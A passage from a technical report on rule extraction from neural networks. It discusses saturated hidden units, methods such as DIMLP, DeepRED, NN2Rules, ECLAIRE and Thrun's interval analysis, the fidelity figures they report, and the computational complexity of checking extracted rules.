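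After step 5 the rules and the network are practically the same, so high fidelity is expected. The drawback is lower accuracy or extra rules. Duch and colleagues describe a task that the single condition x₁ + x₂ > 1 solves perfectly. Rules that test one variable at a time need many small rectangles to approximate that slanted boundary, and they still describe it poorly. The researchers say the procedure is not completely automatic because some data require experimentation, but they report that building the network one unit at a time was often more than a hundred times faster than training a standard network.

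### Activations that are steps by design

Guido Bologna's Discretized Interpretable Multi Layer Perceptron (DIMLP) has discrete units built into its architecture. Its first hidden layer uses a staircase function instead of a smooth curve, so each unit in that layer can output only a fixed set of levels. A unit with a single step would be a threshold unit, and more steps let it pass on more information.

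This design makes the boundary between classes easier to describe with rules. *Symbolic Rule Extraction from the DIMLP Neural Network* attributes the difficulty with standard networks to a boundary that follows an equation with a linear and a logarithmic term. In a DIMLP network, each first-layer unit reads one input, and its output changes only where that input crosses the edge of a step. If a network has two inputs, blood pressure and age, and each passes through a staircase with five levels, the possible inputs fall into at most 25 rectangles. The network gives the same answer everywhere inside a rectangle, so rules of the form "if blood pressure is above 125 and age is below 60" can reproduce its answers exactly.

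Bologna (2000), in *Rule extraction from a multilayer perceptron with staircase activation functions*, reports that the extracted rules always match the network's responses, and that extraction time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Bologna and Hayashi (2017) add that the architecture can learn any classification problem.

DIMLP's 100 per cent match does not rely on the on-or-off assumption. Units above the first hidden layer can have an activation of 0.6, because the rules go directly from the inputs to the answer and never describe those units. However, DIMLP loses resolution because the network cannot distinguish between two patients on the same step. A finer staircase reduces this loss but allows more conditions in the rules. The staircase is also flat between its jumps, where its gradient is zero, so backpropagation has to use a smooth function in its place during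 training.

### Deep networks trained on known functions

González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz (2017) reported the most informative experiment on saturation in *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*. They trained networks on 20 known Boolean functions, so they could compare the extracted rules with the correct answer. The functions had 6 to 14 inputs. Nineteen of them joined randomly selected conditions with alternating "and" and "or", sometimes with a group negated. The other was parity, which depends on whether the number of active inputs is odd or even.

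Each network had three hidden layers. The first had twice as many units as the network had inputs, the third had two, and the second had the average of those two numbers. A network for a function with 6 inputs had hidden layers of 12, 7 and 2 units, and one for a function with 14 inputs had 28, 15 and 2. The units used the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, so a unit is least saturated when its output is 0. González and colleagues trained every network on all possible inputs until it made no mistakes.

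They then retrained the networks in two ways. The first, pruning, removes one link at a time and briefly trains the rest. A link stays out if accuracy remains within 1 per cent of its original value. The second, polarisation, adds a penalty for units whose activations are not extreme enough. For each unit it takes ρ̂, the average size of the activation over all examples without its sign, and compares it with a target ρ of 0.99:

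β · Σ [ρ · log(ρ/ρ̂) + (1 − ρ) · log((1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ̂))]

The sum runs over all hidden units. A unit's term is 0.31 if its average is 0.7, 0.02 if it is 0.95, and zero if it is 0.99. The researchers started with β at 0 and raised it in steps of 0.1. They stopped when the penalty had become small enough or when accuracy fell, in which case they restored the last good weights.

Because the penalty uses an average, it can miss occasional intermediate activations, as can Ishikawa's once it is summed over the examples.

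*Reconstruction of Boolean Functions from Deep Neural Networks* (González, 2017), the thesis behind the paper, gives the average activation of every network and is one of the few sources with measurements of saturation. The table shows means over the 20 networks, calculated from her figures. The second row converts them to the 0-to-1 scale of logistic units.

| | Before retraining | Pruned | Polarised, then pruned |
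|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of activation | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Mean distance from saturation | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Weights equal to zero | 0% | 91% | 57% |

Ordinary training left the hidden units moderately saturated, about as far from the ends of their range as logistic units with outputs of 0.14 and 0.86. Polarisation more than halved that distance, although the results varied from 0.74 to 0.98 on the scale in the first row. Its clear drawback was that far fewer links could be removed.

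González and colleagues interpret the fall to 0.47 as a sign that pruning concentrates the network's logic in fewer units, each of which then needs several intermediate levels. The average alone is weak evidence for this, because it includes units whose output no longer depends on the input. One of the pruned networks kept only about 11 of its 534 links, so most of its 36 hidden units no longer received any signal. Such units have a constant output, which can lie anywhere in their range and still counts towards the average.

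### Whether one threshold per unit was enough

González and colleagues extracted rules with DeepRED, which grows decision trees between neighbouring layers. Each tree uses the activations in one layer to predict whether a unit's activation in the next layer is above some threshold. Normally the tree-learning algorithm C4.5 chooses the thresholds, and it may use several for the same unit. In a second version, the researchers allowed only a threshold of 0, the middle of the activation range, which treats every hidden unit as on or off. They could therefore compare rules from the same network with and without this assumption.

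When C4.5 could choose its thresholds, almost all the extracted rule sets were at least 95 per cent correct. Retraining the network did not significantly change accuracy, but it did make the rules shorter. For one function, "x1, x3 and x5, or x2 and none of x0, x3, x4 and x5", the original network yielded eight expressions with 43 conditions in total, counting those for the hidden units. The polarised and pruned network yielded nine expressions with 16 conditions.

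Restricting every unit to a threshold of 0 clearly reduced accuracy in networks that were pruned but not polarised. It caused no significant loss in networks that were both polarised and pruned, so González and colleagues concluded that a single threshold per unit is enough once units are either minimally or maximally active.

This supports the assumption less strongly than it appears to. The networks that had not been retrained also showed no significant loss with a threshold of 0, even though they were less saturated. Polarisation prevented the damage that pruning would otherwise have caused, but the experiment doesn't show that unpruned networks needed it. With only 20 functions, the experiment could also have missed a modest loss.

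Some runs produced no result. For one function with 12 inputs, the polarised and pruned network gave no usable rules when 0 was the only threshold, because no split on the last hidden layer helped predict the answer. The significance tests left out comparisons with missing results, so this failure did not count against the one-threshold version.

Even the short rule set with 16 conditions contains a unit that is not simply on or off. The function is true if this unit is above 0.88 or at most −0.99, and false in between. A threshold of 0 would separate the two true ranges and group each with part of the false range. The rules would then need information from another unit to tell true from false.

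DeepRED can sometimes reconstruct the network's function from on-or-off activations, because it learns the connection between two layers afresh from examples. SUBSET has to use the network's own weights and biases, so rounding the activations could cause errors in its rules that DeepRED's trees would avoid. The experiment therefore tests whether on-or-off activations still contain enough information to reconstruct the function, which is an easier requirement than the one the earlier methods had to meet.

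The accuracy figures are also an imperfect measure of fidelity. The original networks were perfectly accurate, so the accuracy of a rule set extracted from them equalled its fidelity. But González points out that the pruned networks could be up to 1 per cent less accurate, and she deliberately scored their rules against the original function rather than the pruned network.

González and colleagues also extracted rules from only part of the possible inputs and tested them on the rest. With a quarter of the inputs, rules from polarised and pruned networks beat C4.5 trained directly on the same examples for 16 of 19 functions, even with the single threshold of 0. Rules from networks without retraining were not significantly better than C4.5. Because the networks had been trained on every input, this result shows that saturated, sparse hidden layers made it easier to recover what the networks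 had learned, but not that such networks generalise better. For parity, every version had an accuracy of 50 per cent or less on the unseen inputs.

### Why saturated units learn slowly

Backpropagation multiplies the error signal at each logistic unit with a slope of 1 by a(1 − a), where a is the unit's activation. This factor peaks at 0.25 when a is 0.5, and falls to 0.0475 at 0.95 and 0.0099 at 0.99. For the same error, a unit at 0.99 therefore receives about 1/25 of the correction that a unit at 0.5 receives. Ignoring the weights, an error signal that passes through three layers of units at 0.99 shrinks to about a millionth of its size. For the hyperbolic tangent, the factor is 1 − a², which is about 0.02 at 0.99.

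Saturation does the most harm when a unit is saturated at the wrong end. A unit at 0.99 that should be at 0 has nearly the largest possible error but almost no gradient to correct it.

With a steep sigmoid, a hidden unit learns mainly when its net input is close to zero. At a slope of 1, the activation stays between 0.01 and 0.99 as long as the net input is within 4.6 of zero. That range shrinks to within 0.92 of zero at a slope of 5, and to less than 0.005 at a slope of 1,000. Inside the range, the gradient is larger than before because the slope multiplies it, but a unit outside the range hardly learns.

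This is why most of these methods introduce saturation late or in stages, which lengthens training. In González's experiments, each increase in β took another 1,000 passes through the data, a tenth as many as the original training.

### The same problem in networks of logic gates

Researchers have recently met a similar problem in differentiable logic gate networks. Each unit in such a network should end up as one of the 16 possible two-input logic gates, such as "and" or "or". Backpropagation can't be used to choose between discrete gates, so during training each unit outputs a weighted mixture of all 16. After training, each unit keeps only the gate with the largest weight. The resulting loss in performance is called the "discretization gap".

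*Mind the Gap* (2025) compares the soft and discrete versions of networks with six layers of about 64,000 units each. The two versions differed minimally in accuracy on the MNIST images of handwritten digits and on similar sets of letters and clothing. Large networks can thus be converted completely to true-or-false units with little change in accuracy, at least on these fairly easy images. But these units were trained as mixtures of logic gates from the start, so the result does not carry over to ordinary sigmoid units.

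*Mind the Gap* also describes a way to avoid the conversion. On each forward pass, each unit randomly samples one gate, with higher-weighted gates more likely to be chosen, but the gradient is computed from the soft mixture. The network therefore uses discrete gates throughout training, and its units do not have to saturate first. The drawback is that the gradient is of a slightly different function from the one the network has just computed.

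Choosing the gate with the largest weight can also be a mistake. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025) gives the example of a unit with a weight of 0.4 on "A", 0.3 on "B" and 0.3 on "A or B". Its outputs are 0 when both inputs are off, 0.6 when only B is on, 0.7 when only A is on, and 1 when both are on. This is closest to "A or B", but the conversion picks "A" because it has the largest weight. Rounding these outputs at 0.5, as the on-or-off assumption would, gives "A or B". The paper attributes the error to overlap between the 16 gates, which it also names as the leading cause of vanishing gradients in these networks, and proposes a way to describe each unit without that overlap.

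*Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) reports a distinction that Kim made the same year between two gaps. The "selection gap" comes from replacing each mixture with one gate. The "computation gap" comes from then evaluating those gates as Boolean functions instead of with fractional values. For example, if "and" multiplies its inputs, two inputs of 0.7 give 0.49, which rounds to 0, but rounding the inputs first gives 1. The computation gap disappears when the network's inputs are binary, because a single gate with binary inputs always gives a binary output, so every layer receives binary values. In a sigmoid network with binary inputs, only the first hidden layer is sure to receive binary values.

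The same paper points out that closing the gap entirely would not guarantee the best discrete network. The soft network and its discrete version may agree on every example while another choice of gates performs the task better. A penalty that saturates every hidden unit has the same limitation, because it makes the network and its rules agree, but better rules may still exist.

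## Extraction methods that do not require saturated units

Other researchers left the trained network unchanged and modified the extraction method so that it doesn't have to treat a hidden unit with an activation of 0.6 as true or false. Their results show the drawbacks of both rounding activations and avoiding rounding. The calculations in the worked examples below are original to this report.

### The nearest Boolean function

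Tsukimoto (1997), in *Extracting Propositions from Trained Neural Networks*, approximates each unit by a Boolean function, whose inputs and output are all true or false. He claims that the algorithm works after any kind of training and for any monotone activation function, meaning one that never falls as the net input rises. Tsukimoto (2000), in *Extracting rules from trained neural networks*, repeats these claims in a journal version. The claims suggest that unit-by-unit extraction does not need saturated units.

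Suppose a unit has binary inputs x and output f(x). The nearest Boolean function g, in the least-squares sense, is the one that minimises

Σ_x (f(x) − g(x))²

The sum has one term for each combination of inputs, and g can be 0 or 1 in each term regardless of the others. The nearest Boolean function is therefore 1 wherever f(x) is above 0.5 and 0 wherever it is below, which is the unit's output rounded for each combination of inputs. A threshold unit with the same weights and bias computes the same function, and an unlimited SUBSET search would describe it. For the seven-link unit Z, outputs of 0.40 and 0.79 round to 0 and 1, and the result is again "2 of {A, C, F}".

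This method identifies exactly which units in the first hidden layer are on. In the next layer, the sum runs over combinations of 0s and 1s that the hidden units may never produce. The Boolean function for Z therefore makes the same error as SUBSET when A and C are at 0.85 and F is at 0. Monotonicity doesn't prevent this error, because it guarantees only that a unit's output crosses 0.5 at a single point, not that the output is ever far from 0.5.

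Checking every combination of inputs takes exponential time, so Tsukimoto uses a faster algorithm. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) reports that its running time is polynomial if the rules are limited to a fixed length. The limit can exclude some rules entirely. For example, a search that stops at five conditions finds no rule for a KBANN unit that activates only when all six letters of a DNA pattern are present.

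Tsukimoto tested the method on congressional voting records and the mushroom database, and described the extracted propositions as understandable and accurate. Neither dataset is a hard test of rounding, because simple rules about the inputs alone do well on both. He also extended the method to continuous inputs and applied it to the iris data. In this version, a proposition can express that the output rises or falls in proportion to an input.

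### Thrun's objection and his alternative

In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (1994), Thrun objected to turning each unit into a rule. He argued that this works well only if the network has few links and binary activations, and that researchers often need special training, starting weights or architectures to get such a network. In an ordinary network, many hidden units may jointly represent one feature, in which case no single unit represents anything that a rule could describe.

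Thrun argues that requiring people who want rules to build a suitable network would exclude most existing networks, whose designers gave little thought to rule extraction. It would also discourage graded, distributed representations, which many researchers credit with helping networks to generalise. He doesn't measure how common such representations are, so his argument, like Craven's later criticism, rests on expectations about ordinary networks.

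Thrun's validity interval analysis gives every unit a range in which its activation must lie. To test the rule "if the inputs are within these ranges, the class is C", it starts by assuming that the inputs are within the ranges but the output is on the wrong side of its threshold. It then works forwards and backwards through the layers, narrowing each range with linear programming, which finds the largest and smallest values that a set of linear constraints allows. This removes only activations that the other ranges rule out, so if a range becomes empty, no input can break the rule. The rule is then proved for the original network, without rounding any activations.

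For example, the heavy links of Z can be used to prove the rule "if A and C are both at least 0.9, Z is on" by contradiction. If Z were off, the activations of A, C and F could add up to at most 10.9 / 6.1, or 1.787. But A and C alone add up to at least 1.8, so Z must be on. With 0.85 in place of 0.9, the method correctly finds no contradiction, because Z can then be off.

Any rule the analysis proves is true of the network, but it can fail to prove a rule that is true. Thrun notes that the analysis is too conservative because it handles each layer of weights separately. Each test also needs many runs of linear programming.

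He tried the method on a network that computes the position of a robot arm from the angles of its five joints. Some combinations of angles would drive the arm into its table, and he wanted rules that separate safe combinations from unsafe ones. The search started from random combinations and widened the ranges around each one as long as the proof succeeded. One rule had only two conditions, upper limits on the second and third joint angles, and covered 17.1 per cent of all combinations.

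Most rules covered very little of the space. The first 10 rules together covered 30.2 per cent, the first 100 covered 47.8, the first 1,000 covered 61.6 and the first 10,000 covered 84.4. (The paper's text gives 11 as the number of rules needed to cover half the space, which does not fit these figures.) The later rules were small because each rule describes a box, and these boxes lay close to the curved boundary between safe and unsafe. No finite number of boxes can fill such a space completely. Thrun doubted that compact and accurate rules exist for every network, but his method found short rules for the MONK's problems, where they do exist.

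### Sound rules that leave cases out

Garcez and colleagues published an extraction method in 2001 that queries the network as a whole, so hidden activations never need rounding. Their work also gave later researchers the idea of a minimum activation for active units. They proved that the method is sound (every rule it extracts holds in the network) and complete (its rules cover everything the network does) for one kind of network, which they call regular. Roughly, a network is regular if each input can push the output in only one direction, whatever the other inputs are. The method can then partially order the input combinations so that if one turns the output on, every combination above it does too, and the search can skip those.

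Most trained networks are not regular, because the same input can raise the output through one hidden unit and lower it through another. The method splits such a network into regular subnetworks, extracts rules from each and combines them. The combined rules are still sound, but Garcez and colleagues acknowledge in the 1998 report on the same work that they had to give up completeness.

Unit Z shows that a sound rule can be incomplete. If the minimum activation of an active unit is 0.8, the input from two active units with heavy links to Z may not exceed Z's bias, but the input from three always does. The only sound rule is therefore "if A, C and F, then Z". It never wrongly predicts that Z is on, but it misses every case where just two strongly active units turn Z on.

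Garcez and colleagues use simplification rules to keep the rule sets short, and they report that the extracted rules can reach very high fidelity on textbook examples and real problems. The proof of soundness can't replace these tests, because a set with very few rules can be sound and still not cover most inputs.

### More than two levels per unit

A less drastic change is to divide each unit's activations into several levels. Rudy Setiono and Huan Liu's NeuroRule, from the mid-1990s, groups the activations of each hidden unit into clusters and checks that the network remains accurate when a representative value replaces each activation. It then writes rules from the inputs to the levels and from the levels to the answer. This would fix the problem with the hypothetical network that compares how many inputs are on in two groups of three, because four levels per unit are enough to represent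 every possible count. But the rules would then have to cover 16 combinations of levels instead of 4, and with ten such units, over a million instead of 1,024. DeepRED, which Zilke introduced in *Extracting Rules from Deep Neural Networks*, gives a unit extra levels only where they help. Even so, some of Zilke's runs exceeded the available memory or time.

### Units with no upper end

Since about 2011, many designers have replaced sigmoid units with rectified linear units (ReLUs), because deep networks train better with them. A ReLU outputs 0 if its net input is negative and otherwise outputs the net input. It can therefore be exactly off, but it can't be fully on because its output has no upper limit.

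Treating a ReLU as on or off can fail completely. Suppose a ReLU adds three binary inputs, so that it outputs 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the unit above it is on if it receives more than 1.5. The correct rule is that the unit above is on when at least two of the ReLU's three inputs are 1. If the ReLU's output were treated as either 0 or 1, the unit above would never be on, because it would never receive more than 1.

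Lal and Mithal's NN2Rules avoids this by recording a formula where older methods record a truth value. For each hidden unit, it lists conditions on the inputs, each with the linear formula for the unit's output when that condition holds. For the ReLU in the example, the formula is the sum of the three inputs. For each unit in the next layer, the method combines the conditions of the units that feed it and adds their formulas with the appropriate weights. It then splits the cases again by the sign of the result, which is all that matters at the output.

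With ReLUs, the rules NN2Rules extracts always give the same answer as the network, provided that all inputs are categories or numbers cut into ranges. The guarantee does not extend to sigmoid hidden units. NN2Rules handles those only by using the older on-or-off approximation, in which each unit has a constant output on either side of a threshold.

Exact extraction produces many rules. Lal and Mithal used very small networks, with hidden layers of 6 and 3 units, on four standard data sets. The full rule lists have a fidelity of 100 per cent. Lal and Mithal also made a short list for each network by dropping all rules that matched no training example. The table compares the fidelity of the short lists on test examples with that of a simplified version of Trepan.

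| Data | Rules in full list | Rules in short list | Fidelity of short list | Fidelity of Trepan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 94.9% |
| Contraception | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.6% |
| Nursery places | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 98.4% |
| Cars | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 95.1% |

A list of 12,802 rules is too long to read as an explanation, and the short lists lose part of the exact method's gain. On the car data, leaving out just 19 rules lowered performance by 5.5 percentage points, and the short list did slightly worse than Trepan. A program can still use the full list, for example to find which rule produced a particular mistake.

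### Learning rules from the activations

In *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021) gave up exactness to deal with the size problem. They traced DeepRED's difficulties to the way it joins layers. DeepRED replaces each condition in a rule with a set of rules about the layer below, then forms every combination of one rule from each set. A rule with three conditions, each replaced by four rules, becomes 64 rules, and the number multiplies again at the next layer.

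ECLAIRE treats the layers independently. For each hidden layer, a decision-tree program learns rules that predict the network's answer from that layer's activations. It then learns, for each of these rules, to predict from the original inputs whether all the rule's conditions hold. ECLAIRE pools the resulting rules from all layers and predicts by a vote among them. Its running time is polynomial because it never has to multiply out rules for separate conditions. It works with both sigmoid units and ReLUs because it needs only their activations.

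The table gives average fidelity on test examples, with the average number of rules in brackets. The first method, a black-box baseline, learns a tree-based rule set from the inputs and the network's outputs. The DeepRED figures come from a version that uses a newer decision-tree program.

| Task | Black box | DeepRED | ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or with eight irrelevant inputs | 53.0% (1) | 88.1% (9,150) | 91.4% (87) |
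| Breast cancer, immunohistochemical subtype | 93.0% (22) | 92.3% (4,141) | 94.7% (48) |
| Breast cancer, histological subtype | 89.3% (13) | 89.3% (599) | 89.4% (30) |
| MAGIC, particle physics | 85.4% (58) | 81.0% (5,143) | 87.4% (396) |
| MiniBooNE, particle physics | 94.1% (151) | 86.4% (263) | 94.6% (1,485) |
| Letter recognition, 26 classes | 60.3% (468) | 4.1% (16,203) | 55.7% (1,219) |

Using hidden activations helped greatly on exclusive-or, where neither relevant input predicts the class alone, because the network's hidden layers had already combined the two. The black-box method found no rules for this task. ECLAIRE scored between 0.1 and 2 points higher than the black-box method on the four real tasks with two classes, but always produced more rules. It did worse on letters. DeepRED's figures for the three largest tasks partly reflect heavy pruning, without which most runs did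 not finish within six hours.

DeepRED and ECLAIRE can both put thresholds anywhere on a unit's activation range, but their fidelity on most of these tasks is around 90 per cent, similar to that of MofN's rules in Craven's experiments. Keeping intermediate activations therefore does not guarantee high fidelity when a method learns its rules from a limited number of examples. The comparison does not show that rounding is harmless, because the tasks and networks differ.

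Some recent methods extract rules without describing the hidden units. Alsowail, Ho and Mackie (2026), in *From MLPs to Logic*, fit a decision tree to a network's outputs and turn its branches into logical rules. They state that these rules do not represent the network exactly. On a breast-cancer data set, the network had an accuracy of 0.94 and the 14 extracted rules had an accuracy of 0.89. Removing three of the rules raised their accuracy to 0.92, but more accurate diagnoses do not necessarily mean that the rules match the network more closely.

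### How hard it is to check a rule

After extracting a rule under the on-or-off assumption, one may want to know whether it holds for every possible input. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, proves that this problem is co-NP-complete for networks of ReLUs and for networks of threshold units with weights and biases of −1, 0 or 1. A counterexample is easy to confirm once found, but no known method can quickly establish, in every case, that none exists.

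For ReLUs, the proof turns a logical formula into a network whose output reaches 1 only if some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. The rule "the output is always below 1" then holds exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula, which is famously hard to decide.

For threshold units, Wurm's proof puts the hard formula in the rule's condition and gives the rule an impossible conclusion. The rule then holds only if its condition can never be true, whatever the network does, so the proof has little bearing on the short conditions that SUBSET and MofN produce. But by Liu and colleagues' NP-hardness result for threshold networks, even a rule with no conditions, "the output is always off", is hard to check.

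The difficulty comes from joining units together. A conjunction can be checked for a single threshold unit by giving every link that the rule leaves out its least favourable value and adding up the weights. Each step of an extraction can thus be easy to verify even when the finished rule, which leads from the inputs to the answer, is hard to verify. These are worst-case results, and small problems remain manageable. A computer can quickly run all 432 MONK's examples through a network, but there are about 2 × 10^34 possible DNA sequences of the length used in the promoter task.

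Wurm also asks whether a finite set of rules can specify a ReLU network's exact output for every real-valued input. It can only if the output is constant. Each rule would assign one value to a whole region, so the output would take finitely many values, and a continuous function can't jump from one value to another. This limit doesn't apply to NN2Rules, whose inputs are categorical and whose rules only have to give the class.

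Wurm's results do not cover sigmoid networks, because he would first have to specify how precisely the network computes its outputs. Proving a rule for the rounded threshold network does not prove it for the sigmoid network, which may behave differently wherever its hidden units are unsaturated, so the rule has to be checked against the original weights and activations. Wurm writes that, to his knowledge, nobody had attempted to verify extracted rules before, but Thrun's interval method does this for sigmoid networks. When it fails to prove a rule, a researcher can still search for a counterexample among inputs that only just meet the rule's conditions.
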